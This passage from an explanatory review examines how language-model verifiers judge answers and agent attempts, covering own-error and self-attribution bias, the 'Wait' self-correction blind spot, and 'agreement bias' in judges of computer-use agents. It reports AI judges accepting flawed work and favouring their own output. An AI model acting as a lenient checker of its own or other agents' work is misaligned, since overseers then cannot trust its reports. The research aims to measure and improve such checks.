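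A verifier's TNR therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator. The next table shows how this affects verifier gain for a hypothetical verifier that treats all authors alike. The two TNRs come from Qwen2.5-72B, and the other figures are assumed.

| Solver | Solver accuracy | TPR | TNR | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 90% | 68% | 23.8 points |
| Strong, if its errors were as easy to spot | 80% | 90% | 68% | 11.8 points |
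| Strong | 80% | 90% | 17% | 1.3 points |

If this verifier is itself the strong solver, checking its own answers adds 1.3 points. Checking two solvers from other families, one weak and one as strong as itself, adds an average of 12.5 points. A comparison like Lu and colleagues' would therefore find a large advantage for cross-family verification, even though this verifier has no preference for its own work.

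Their results therefore can't establish an own-error effect. The own-error odds ratios from the medical audit are stronger evidence, because the audit's regression controlled for how convincing each generator's mistakes were. The same kind of regression should work on Lu and colleagues' verdicts.

Reusing a verifier's rates on a different solver is risky for the same reason, as Fiedler's results showed. If a team used the 68% TNR measured on the weak solver to correct the strong solver's acceptance rate, the Rogan-Gladen formula would estimate the strong solver's accuracy at 97.6%, when it is 80%.

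Developers gain most from verification when the generator is weak to medium in strength. When GPT-4o checked answers to fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. A better verifier helped little with a strong generator. On answers from Qwen2.5-72B, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B added more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

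### Verifiers and similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also measured the relatedness of two models more directly, by how similar their solutions are. They used a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity between the two models' solutions over all problems. The 12 models formed 24 ordered pairs within families and 108 across them.

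Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. Gains from verification also fell clearly as similarity rose across families, but within families they were too small to show a strong relationship. The analysis leaves out self-verification, which provides only one data point per model.

Similarity could again be a proxy for model strength. Two accurate models produce similar solutions partly because both are right, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models also have more mistakes in common.

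An analysis in the appendix removes much of this problem. Lu and colleagues measured how predictable each solver's text was to each verifier, using the average log-likelihood per token, and subtracted the solver's average across all verifiers. The result shows whether a solver's text is more predictable to one verifier than to others. Because this compares verifiers on the same solver, differences in strength between solvers should have little influence on it.

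Verifiers still accepted more of a solver's mistakes when its text was unusually predictable to them, with a slope of 0.24 within families and 0.46 across them. Across families, verifier gain fell as predictability rose (slope −0.18), but within families it rose slightly (0.04).

This is the study's best evidence that something besides the solver's strength matters. However, some verifiers may find every solver's text more predictable and also be more lenient with every solver. Subtracting each verifier's average as well would correct for that. Even then, the result would not show whether familiar wording or shared mistakes caused the extra acceptance.

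### Models that already check their work

Strong reasoning models may gain little from checking their answers because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "double-check". They found at least one in 73% to 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

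If a model has already corrected every mistake it can recognise, it will probably accept the ones that remain. A model from another family might still catch them. Self-verification would then look worse than cross-family verification even if the model had no bias towards answers it wrote.

The phrase counts fit this explanation but don't test it very well. Each side has only two families, and they differ in training, accuracy and solution length. A longer solution is more likely to contain "wait" or "mistake", and neither word proves that the model checked anything or found an error.

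Another result from the same study suggests that spontaneous checking isn't the whole explanation. Post-training raised the false acceptance rate and lowered the gain in self-verification for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, yet Qwen2.5 models hardly ever wrote the checking phrases. Post-training also improved solver accuracy, by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. More accurate solvers leave less room for improvement, and their remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

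Lu and colleagues also suggest that post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, so resampling changes less. This could limit the benefit of actual rejection sampling, but it would not by itself lower the calculated gain, which is computed from only one round of verdicts.

A cleaner test would have the same verifiers judge one model's answers written with and without extended reasoning. If spontaneous checking is responsible, the model should be much worse at catching its own errors in the answers written with extended reasoning, and the decline should be smaller for verifiers from other families.

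### Why some tasks gain more

Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME produced larger gains than matrix multiplication and the four multiple-choice benchmarks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how much work checking takes. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than filling in a hard grid. Checking a claim about chemistry usually requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

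The answer format may also contribute, if verifiers solve each problem again and accept only matching answers. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely give the same answer. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two wrong models would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, and real models do so more often than that. Matrix multiplication doesn't fit this explanation, because wrong products should rarely match either.

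Zhou and colleagues found signs that some verifiers do work this way. On hard reasoning problems, many of which had only three or four options, balanced accuracy fell below the 50% that a verifier would get by accepting everything. A verifier that compares answers and always gets three-option questions wrong would reject every right answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, because there are two wrong options. Its TPR would be zero, its TNR about 50% and its balanced accuracy about 25%.

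The same strategy would explain why verifiers' TPRs fell on harder problems. When their own solutions were wrong, they rejected right answers that differed from theirs. TNRs did not vary consistently with difficulty, except that the two reasoning models rejected more wrong answers on easier problems.

### Frontier models on olympiad mathematics

The models in these two studies were mostly small. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions by three of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote step-by-step solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended response. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and judged 780 of the steps wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake.

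Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. The table shows the reported rates for six of them, with d′ and c calculated from those rates under the equal-variance assumption.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 2.38 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 1.97 | −0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 1.90 | −0.65 |
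| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 1.80 | −1.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1.03 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 0.88 | −1.71 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that weaker verifiers mark almost every step correct because they can't find mistakes. This seems true of GPT-4.1 and Llama, which have a low d′ and a very lenient threshold. Claude is different because its d′ is close to Gemini's. If Claude were strict enough to accept only 88.2% of right steps, it would reject about 73% of wrong ones, which would close most of the 35-point gap.

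Comparing TNRs is fairer when the TPR is fixed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this by allowing a verifier to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Under that limit, gpt-oss-120B rejected 54.4% of invalid solutions on Hard2Verify when it gave one verdict per solution and 69.2% when it gave 16, according to the summary in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The 69.2% figure is somewhat optimistic because the threshold was chosen using the same solutions it was tested on.

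Repeated verdicts help here because they provide a graded score, so a developer can choose how many of the 16 must be negative before rejecting a solution. Pandit and colleagues found almost no benefit from repeated verdicts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but they used a simple majority, which fixes that threshold. The difference in models may also matter.

### Gemini's errors were hard for GPT-5 too

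When the three models that wrote the solutions also judged them, Gemini rejected a smaller share of its own wrong steps than of either other model's. The simplest explanation is that Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot, rather than that Gemini was worse at spotting errors because they were its own. GPT-5 also rejected a smaller share of Gemini's wrong steps than of its own or Claude's. All three verifiers found Claude's mistakes the easiest to spot.

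Gemini could still have an own-error effect on top of this, but a crossed comparison like the medical audit's would be imprecise with three generators and 200 solutions, especially since one early error can make all the later steps wrong.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 critiques its own work more reliably than Gemini does. For the same reason, this doesn't quite follow, because GPT-5's mistakes may have been easier to catch.

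The pattern was different for correct steps, which GPT-5 and Gemini were each more likely to accept if they had written them themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. One model writing more clearly than the other can't explain both preferences, because each model favoured its own steps. A model may find it easier to follow an argument that it would have made itself, which would raise its TPR on its own work without making it more lenient towards mistakes.

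### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that each model got right with the share of its own steps that it judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a verifier that accepts everything gets exactly the same score for both. If s is the share of steps that are right, the difference between the scores is

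checking score − solving score = (1 − s) × TNR − s × (1 − TPR)

The difference is positive whenever the verifier rejects a larger number of wrong steps than right ones. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which caught only a tenth of the wrong steps, judged 61.4% of all steps correctly, while 58.1% of the steps were right.

By contrast, the workshop paper *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. It also finds that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and often miss a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Giving the models explicit criteria made their checking more accurate.

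The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the comparison depends on how many of the answers are right. If the verifier with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% solves 80% of problems, it judges 81.8% of its own answers correctly, so checking looks slightly easier than solving. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy is only 60.5%, so checking looks much harder.

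### Models released in 2026

Recent models still accept many invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted 94.0% of valid proofs and rejected 49.0% of invalid ones. GPT-5.2, a slightly older model, accepted 66.9% and rejected 65.0%. The benchmark ranks GPT-5.2 higher because it uses the harmonic mean of the two rates, which penalises a large difference between them. Yet Gemini separates valid from invalid proofs better, with a d′ of 1.53 compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.2. If Gemini were strict enough to accept only 66.9% of valid proofs, as GPT-5.2 did, the equal-variance model predicts that it would reject about 86% of invalid ones.

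Verifiers also reject some wrong solutions for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* has a second score that credits a verdict only if the verifier's explanation and error location match the experts' notes. On this score, Gemini's TNR falls to 39.1% and GPT-5.2's to 50.8%. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reaches 55.8%. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 93.7% of flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it identified it in only 62.7%.

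*Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a recent cross-family test. GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on many subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro verified the answers in an exchange between the two models. GPT-5.5 was right on 45.6% of the questions. The exchange ended in acceptance on 52% of the questions, and 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, a verifier gain of 13.4 points. These figures imply a TPR of about 67% and a TNR of about 61%.

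Mathematics again gained more than biology and medicine, which depend heavily on factual knowledge. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 61% to 76.7% among accepted answers, while in biology and medicine it rose from 41% to 50.0%. In engineering, it fell from 40% to 31.2%, though there were only 25 questions.

The programs that models write to check agents' work tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting good work. In *VerifierBench*, GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected 97.5% of bad work but accepted only 78.3% of good work. Kimi K3's did about as well, at 97.5% and 79.5%. Claude Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.6 Sol's programs both rejected 95.6% of bad work, but they accepted only 63.4% and 54.5% of good work, respectively. These rates of rejecting bad work aren't comparable with those for direct verdicts, because a program that looks for one exact result will also reject good work that reaches the goal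 in another way.

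## The same mistake presented as the model's own or as someone else's

The comparisons so far usually changed the answer when they changed its author. Even in the medical audit, which hid who wrote each answer, different models' mistakes differed in content and wording. A cleaner test of apparent authorship uses an identical mistake and changes only where it appears, so its plausibility and style stay the same. A model that is lenient with everyone, or that lacks the knowledge to see the mistake, should be equally likely to catch it in both places.

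*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses the format of chat models to make this comparison. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. Some interfaces let a researcher write the start of the assistant's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. Tsui put each wrong answer either in the assistant's turn, for the model to continue (an internal error), or in the user's message after the question, for the model to answer in a new turn (an external error).

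The mistakes come from three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a worked solution to each one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, each containing a real mistake made by a language model that was not one of those tested.

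### The blind spot formula

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each response ended with the right answer. Tsui combines the two resulting accuracies into a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error / accuracy after an external error)

The blind spot counts as zero if the model never reaches the right answer after an external error. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time after an external error and 1.9% after an internal one, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%.

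Because the formula is a ratio, a small gap can produce a large blind spot. On PRM800K-SC, Llama's accuracies were 18.1% and 2.0%, a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 89%. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger gap on the same dataset, 43.5 points, but a smaller blind spot, 76%.

Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracies and the blind spots calculated from them. (The three blind spots average 64.0% because the formula gives a slightly different result for average accuracies than for individual models.)

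| Dataset | Accuracy, external error | Accuracy, internal error | Accuracy, internal error plus "Wait" | Blind spot | Blind spot with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 45.2% | −5.2% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 9.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 67.7% | 18.7% |

On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the internal errors and Qwen3-14B only 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui tested, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the easiest dataset, where it corrected 99.7% of external errors but only 42.7% of internal ones.

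Missing knowledge can't explain most of these failures. On GSM8K-SC, the accuracies differ by 69.8 points, so on at least 69.8% of the problems, the average model found the right answer after an external error but not after the identical internal one.

### What else changes with the apparent author

The model's task also differs between the two conditions. After an external error, the model has to reply to someone who has just proposed an answer, which encourages it to check that answer. It can also ignore the proposal and solve the problem from scratch. After an internal error, the answer is already complete and the model can stop, as it does in Tsui's example of a model whose turn begins by claiming that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who appears to be speaking from where the text stands in the conversation, so Tsui makes claims about "conversational role"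 rather than authorship.

In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and then saw its own reasoning and answer again, either as its previous turn or as another participant's solution. A note then claimed that a different, wrong option was correct, and Qwen replied in a new turn in both conditions. On questions that Qwen answered correctly only some of the time, the note turned 27.6% of its right answers wrong when it saw no earlier solution. Showing the solution reduced this effect by 22.3 points when it was presented as Qwen's own and by 22.2 points when it was presented as someone else's.

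Apparent authorship therefore made almost no difference, although Ni can't rule out an effect of five points. Having an earlier answer in the context also made mistakes harder to correct. When Qwen had been wrong, a note giving the right option led it to correct 80.2% of its answers if the context contained no earlier solution, but only 23.3% if it contained Qwen's own. Some of Tsui's gap may likewise come from having a finished answer in the context, or from having to continue it, whoever appears to have written it. Ni's comparison of authors is weak evidence for this, because it tested only one model, and only on right answers challenged by bad advice.

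By contrast, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ratings distinguished working code patches from failing ones less well when the patches appeared as the model's own earlier output.

### Correcting is not the same as rejecting

The models Tsui tested never gave a verdict. A model had to reach the right answer to succeed, so one that noticed the mistake and then made another counted as a failure. The accuracies are therefore rough lower limits on the TNR. The automatic scorer also recorded whether the model had backtracked or admitted a mistake, which is closer to a verdict, but the blind spot formula doesn't use those labels.

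A more serious limitation is that every answer in the benchmark is wrong. Without right answers there is no TPR, so nobody can calculate Youden's J or d′ from the results. Suppose a model disputed every answer that users proposed and accepted every answer in its own turn. If it solved the problems correctly when it disputed them, it could have a blind spot of 100% without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones in either place.

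In a signal detection model that treats corrections as rejections, the threshold would have to shift by about 2.1 standard deviations to raise the correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 18.3% to 88.1%. If only the threshold changed, a model that accepts 99% of right solutions in its own turn would accept just 60% of the same solutions from a user. That seems too low for school mathematics, so a stricter threshold is probably not the whole explanation. Testing right solutions in both positions would show whether it is.

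### Appending "Wait"

Tsui found that reasoning models often begin with "Wait" when responding to their own errors, and tried adding the word after the mistake in the other models' turns. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 18.3% to about 61%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait".

This is further evidence that the models could have corrected many of the mistakes. It doesn't show that "Wait" makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because Tsui did not try it on right answers. The word may itself hint that something is wrong. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested this more directly by comparing the effect of adding "Wait," to flawed reasoning with that of adding an outright admission, "Wait, I made a mistake". When "Wait," led a model to reflect explicitly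 on the reasoning, its accuracy was about the same as after the admission; otherwise, it was about the same as with no addition.

A hint that an answer is wrong is always true in a benchmark of mistakes but would usually be false in practice. If 925 of 1,000 answers were right and "Wait" corrected an additional 61.3% of the wrong ones, as on GSM8K-SC, it would fix about 46 more answers. It would do more harm than good if it also made the model replace more than 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. If it fixed only a tenth of the wrong answers, that threshold would be 0.8%.

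*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides some evidence of such a drawback outside mathematics. It tested adding "Wait a minute" to the start of models' responses to requests for information, using 500 requests per model and language. The phrase could make models object to false statements more often, sometimes as often as when they were directly asked to verify the statement. But some of these gains came with more objections to statements that weren't false.

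### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models had small blind spots in Tsui's test, and some were negative, meaning the models did better after an internal error than after an external one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model retrained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC 91.6% of the time after internal errors and 88.9% after external ones. It still had a blind spot of 11.3% on the trivial questions.

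The Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended reasoning. After an internal error, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy was 11.7% without extended reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the accuracy without extended reasoning to 86.8%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training non-reasoning models, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the medians are 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such output, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were mathematical, so the improvement on mathematics probably came from learning a general habit of correction.

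Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, also trace the word "wait" to training data. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the 18 began to use "wait" regularly. When 14 such base models were fine-tuned on reasoning traces instead, 13 began to use it regularly.

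Kou and colleagues also tested models on correct steps, which Tsui's benchmark lacks. They gave models a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recorded how often the models followed each with "wait", "hmm" or a similar word. During one reinforcement learning run on OLMo-3, an open model that already used "wait", the model's use of these words distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also used them more readily overall. In a verifier, this would mean a higher d′ and a stricter threshold. The same combination could explain why reasoning models have small blind spots.

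Models may also learn to correct a planted error more easily than their own. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training models on varying proportions of solutions that replaced a wrong candidate answer with the right one did not make them more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models improved mainly by getting the first answer right more often.

### The models' own mistakes

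None of the tested models made the mistakes in Tsui's three main datasets. This keeps the comparison fair, but the 64.5% applies to text that only appears to be the model's own. As Tsui points out, it is not an estimate of how often models overlook their real mistakes.

Tsui therefore also collected wrong answers that three small models had given and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of its own mathematical errors in one collection, compared with 65.2% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC. Some of the problems were much harder, but excluding the two hardest sources raised the figure only to 12.4%.

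Changing the apparent author helped these small models correct few of their real mistakes. Shared ignorance explains this well, since the models had already failed on these problems. A planted error, by contrast, may be in a problem that the model can easily solve.

Even the few successes may have little to do with authorship. Tsui gives the models an accuracy of zero in the internal condition because the test includes only errors they left uncorrected. A second attempt will sometimes succeed by chance, especially on problems a model gets right some of the time. Asking each question again without showing the old answer would reveal how many successes came just from trying again.

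### Proposed mechanisms

Tsui looked for the effect of conversational role in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded each model's activations at the last token of a mistake, presented once as the model's own (an internal error) and once as someone else's (an external error), and averaged the difference over many examples. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an internal error made its state more like the one after an external error. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting it at moderate strength raised accuracy after internal errors from 1.9% to 25.8% for Llama and from 19.0% to 31.4% for Qwen. A random change of the same size had no effect on Llama's accuracy. Accuracy after external errors was 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen, so the subtraction closed only part of the gap.

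"Wait" seems to work differently, because it barely moved the activations in this direction. As with "Wait", the test included no right answers, so the change may have made the models more likely to revise any answer, right or wrong.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They use a matrix to represent the total change in a small disturbance to a model's internal state as the model generates text. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly applying the matrix makes every disturbance die out. They claim that a blind spot occurs if and only if ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then persist and it can no longer detect them.

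The theory doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It treats an internal error as a disturbance that grows during generation and an external error as fixed text that the model reads, but in Tsui's experiment the model reads both as fixed text.

The explanation of "Wait" also contradicts itself. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction word a strength κ and claim that it works if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Their proof requires ρ + κ(1 + ρ) < 1, which gives the opposite condition, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They put the strength of "Wait" at 0.243 and test it with ρ = 0.95, which makes the left side of the proof's condition 1.42. By their own argument, "Wait" should therefore cause a blind spot instead of removing it. The theory also predicts no blind spot at ρ = 0.95 before "Wait" is added.

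The experiments offer little support either. Petrova and Vejsiu report that models with ρ above 1 had blind spots of about 60% to 70%, while models with ρ below 1 had much smaller ones. But their theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the close numerical match they report comes from a line fitted to the data. Their main table also lists a blind spot of 64.5% before any intervention, supposedly for four language models. But the rates they give elsewhere for those four models average 35.7%, and 64.5% is exactly the average Tsui reports for his 14 models.

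## Judging whether computer-use agents completed their tasks

Verifiers also judge AI agents that operate websites and desktop software. An agent's attempt often leaves only a series of screenshots and actions, such as clicks and typed text, with no short answer to check. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested how well vision-language models tell successful attempts from failed ones, across more than 13 model families and 28 prompt templates. They call the models' tendency to accept flawed attempts "agreement bias".

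The agents attempted 910 tasks from VisualWebArena, which imitates a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum, and 369 from OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the web tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate computers, completed 22% of the desktop tasks. Each verifier received the task, the screenshots and the actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It labelled each attempt "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as acceptance.

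### Repairing the answer key

Both benchmarks use a script for each task to check the result, for example whether the right item is in the shopping cart. These scripts can be wrong. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts by web agents on five benchmarks, including VisualWebArena. The official scripts accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts judged successful.

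A script that is too strict makes a good verifier look lenient, as the scoring mistakes in the trivia studies did. On the expert-labelled VisualWebArena attempts, the original scripts accepted 58.2% of successes and rejected 95.9% of failures. A perfect verifier measured against those scripts would appear to have a TNR of about 85%.

Andrade and colleagues therefore repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, making only changes that required no subjective judgment. Some scripts required a step that was missing from the task instructions, such as opening the item's own page, so the researchers added it to the instructions. Other scripts contained wrong prices or mishandled punctuation. A few accepted failed attempts, including one kind that accepted any attempt where an image classifier found the requested object in any picture on the page. On the expert-labelled attempts, the repaired scripts accepted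 92% of successes and rejected every failure.

If the repaired scripts also missed 8% of successes in the main experiment, a perfect verifier would have a TNR of about 92%. The scripts' remaining faults therefore can't explain TNRs near 50%.

The desktop labels are less certain. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses human labels for OSWorld attempts to get more reliable labels than the scripts provide. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a model review suspected errors in several benchmarks' labels without telling it which verdict came from the benchmark and which from the paper's verifier. The model agreed with the verifier on 63% of them, most clearly on OSWorld.

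### High recall and missed failures

The table gives the rates for ordinary verification, with "(T)" marking models that reasoned at length before their verdict.

| Verifier | Web TPR | Web TNR | Desktop TPR | Desktop TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 28% | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 91% | 26% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (T) | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
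| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94% | 31% | 99% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 52% | 93% | 76% |
| o1 (T) | 80% | 62% | – | – |
| o4-mini (T) | 89% | 59% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5 Nano (T) | 78% | 58% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (T) | 83% | 71% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 49% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 47% | 100% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B (T) | 85% | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 42% | 100% | 46% |

According to the paper's summary, failure detection fell as low as 50% in verifiers with recall (another name for TPR) above 90%. But in the paper's tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 34% of failures overall and only 26% of those on the web tasks.

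Most desktop attempts failed, so a verifier that rejected all of them would have been 78% accurate. Nine of the 13 verifiers were less accurate than that.

Some of the differences between models come from their thresholds for declaring success. On the web tasks, o1 rejected twice as many failures as GPT-4.1 Mini, but its d′ was only slightly higher (1.15 compared with 1.06). The criterion c was −0.27 for o1 and −1.03 for GPT-4.1 Mini, which means GPT-4.1 Mini had a much lower threshold.

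Short attempts were the hardest to judge. For three comparable models, the average TNR on desktop tasks was 41% for attempts of up to ten steps and 89% for attempts of more than 30. Andrade and colleagues explain that long attempts have usually gone visibly wrong, for example because the agent kept opening irrelevant programs.

### Attempts by other models' agents

A model can show agreement bias even when it judges another model's work. The agent in the web test was built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the verifiers. But GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and the two Qwen3 models without extended reasoning judged the same attempts and accepted 48% to 58% of the failures. No verifier shared a model with the desktop agent, yet most still leaned towards "success".

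Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared more lenient with the agent built on its own model, rejecting 47% of that agent's failures compared with 63% of those by an agent built on GPT-4o. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash also rejected fewer of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures, at 28% compared with 42%. The Gemini 2.5 agent was the stronger of the two, and its failures seem to have been harder for both verifiers to recognise, as Zhou and colleagues found with strong generators in mathematics.

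These four rates allow a small version of the medical audit's crossed comparison. When the agent was Gemini 2.5 rather than GPT-4o, the odds of accepting a failure were 1.92 times as high for the Gemini 2.5 verifier and 1.86 times as high for the Gemini 2.0 verifier. Dividing the first number by the second gives an own-error odds ratio of about 1.03, compared with 2.3 to 8.5 in the medical audit. If each rate comes from all 910 tasks, the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

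The comparison includes only two verifiers, and because they are related, Gemini 2.0 may miss some of the same errors as Gemini 2.5. The verifiers were also given mostly screenshots and clicks, so a preference for familiar wording could have had little effect.

### Rating scales, reasoning and repeated verdicts

Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test several common ways of improving a judge.

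| How Gemini gave its verdict | Web TPR | Web TNR | Desktop TPR | Desktop TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Step-by-step, only "success" or "failure" | 90% | 36% | 99% | 61% |
| Step-by-step, most common of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| After extended reasoning | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
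| Extended reasoning, most common of eight | 91% | 55% | 95% | 71% |

Removing the "partial success" option lowered the web TNR by 11 points. Gemini seems to have used that option for many flawed attempts that it otherwise labeled successes. The TPR stayed at 90%, so the option had helped Gemini catch failures without making it reject more successes. Finer scales brought no further benefit. When Gemini rated its confidence from 1 to 10, 74% of the web attempts received a score in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half had succeeded. The scores still clustered near the top when Andrade and colleagues reordered and reworded the options.

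Extended reasoning helped most, raising the TNR by 8 points on the web and 10 on the desktop with little or no loss of TPR. But Gemini still accepted 45% of the web failures. Step-by-step reasoning often justified the wrong verdict. In one case, Gemini approved an agent that had added the first search result to the cart when the task was to buy the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging.

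A prompt from earlier research with detailed criteria for web tasks gave a TPR of 83% and a TNR of 53%. Its d′ was 1.03, compared with 1.21 for ordinary step-by-step verdicts, so its higher TNR came from strictness alone. The judge given this prompt saw only the last screenshot, so it may have missed useful evidence.

Voting made almost no difference. Gemini's individual verdicts were right on 48% of the web failures, and so was the most common verdict out of eight. As with the 14 judges of programming feedback, voting can't correct an error that most of the verdicts share. It only makes the verdict more consistent, whether right or wrong. If each verdict has a 20% chance of accepting a particular failed attempt, a majority of nine will accept it only 2% of the time, but if the chance is 80%, the majority will accept it 98% of the time.

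Sun and colleagues got a similar result with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Using ten runs instead of one raised a judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5% on *OSReward* (2026), a collection of attempts that three people labelled independently. On the hard part of the collection, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 58.5%.

### Self-Grounded Verification

Andrade and colleagues propose a method that uses two separate requests to the same model. The first contains the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions. The model responds by describing how people typically accomplish such a task. The second request contains the full attempt and this description, with a warning that the description may include irrelevant details. The model then reasons about the attempt before giving a verdict. Jin and colleagues later tried the method on medical images.

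For the deodorant task, the model's description included filtering the results, sorting them by price, checking the packaging and completing the purchase. Given this list, the verifier detected that the agent had neither checked the packaging nor compared prices. It changed its verdict from "success" to "partial success", which counts as a rejection.

Requesting the description separately matters more than the description itself. When Gemini wrote the description and judged the attempt in a single reply, its TNR on the web tasks was 49%, barely above the usual 47%. Splitting the same prompt into two requests raised it to 67%, and a specialised first prompt raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that when a model can already see the attempt, it writes a description to fit it.

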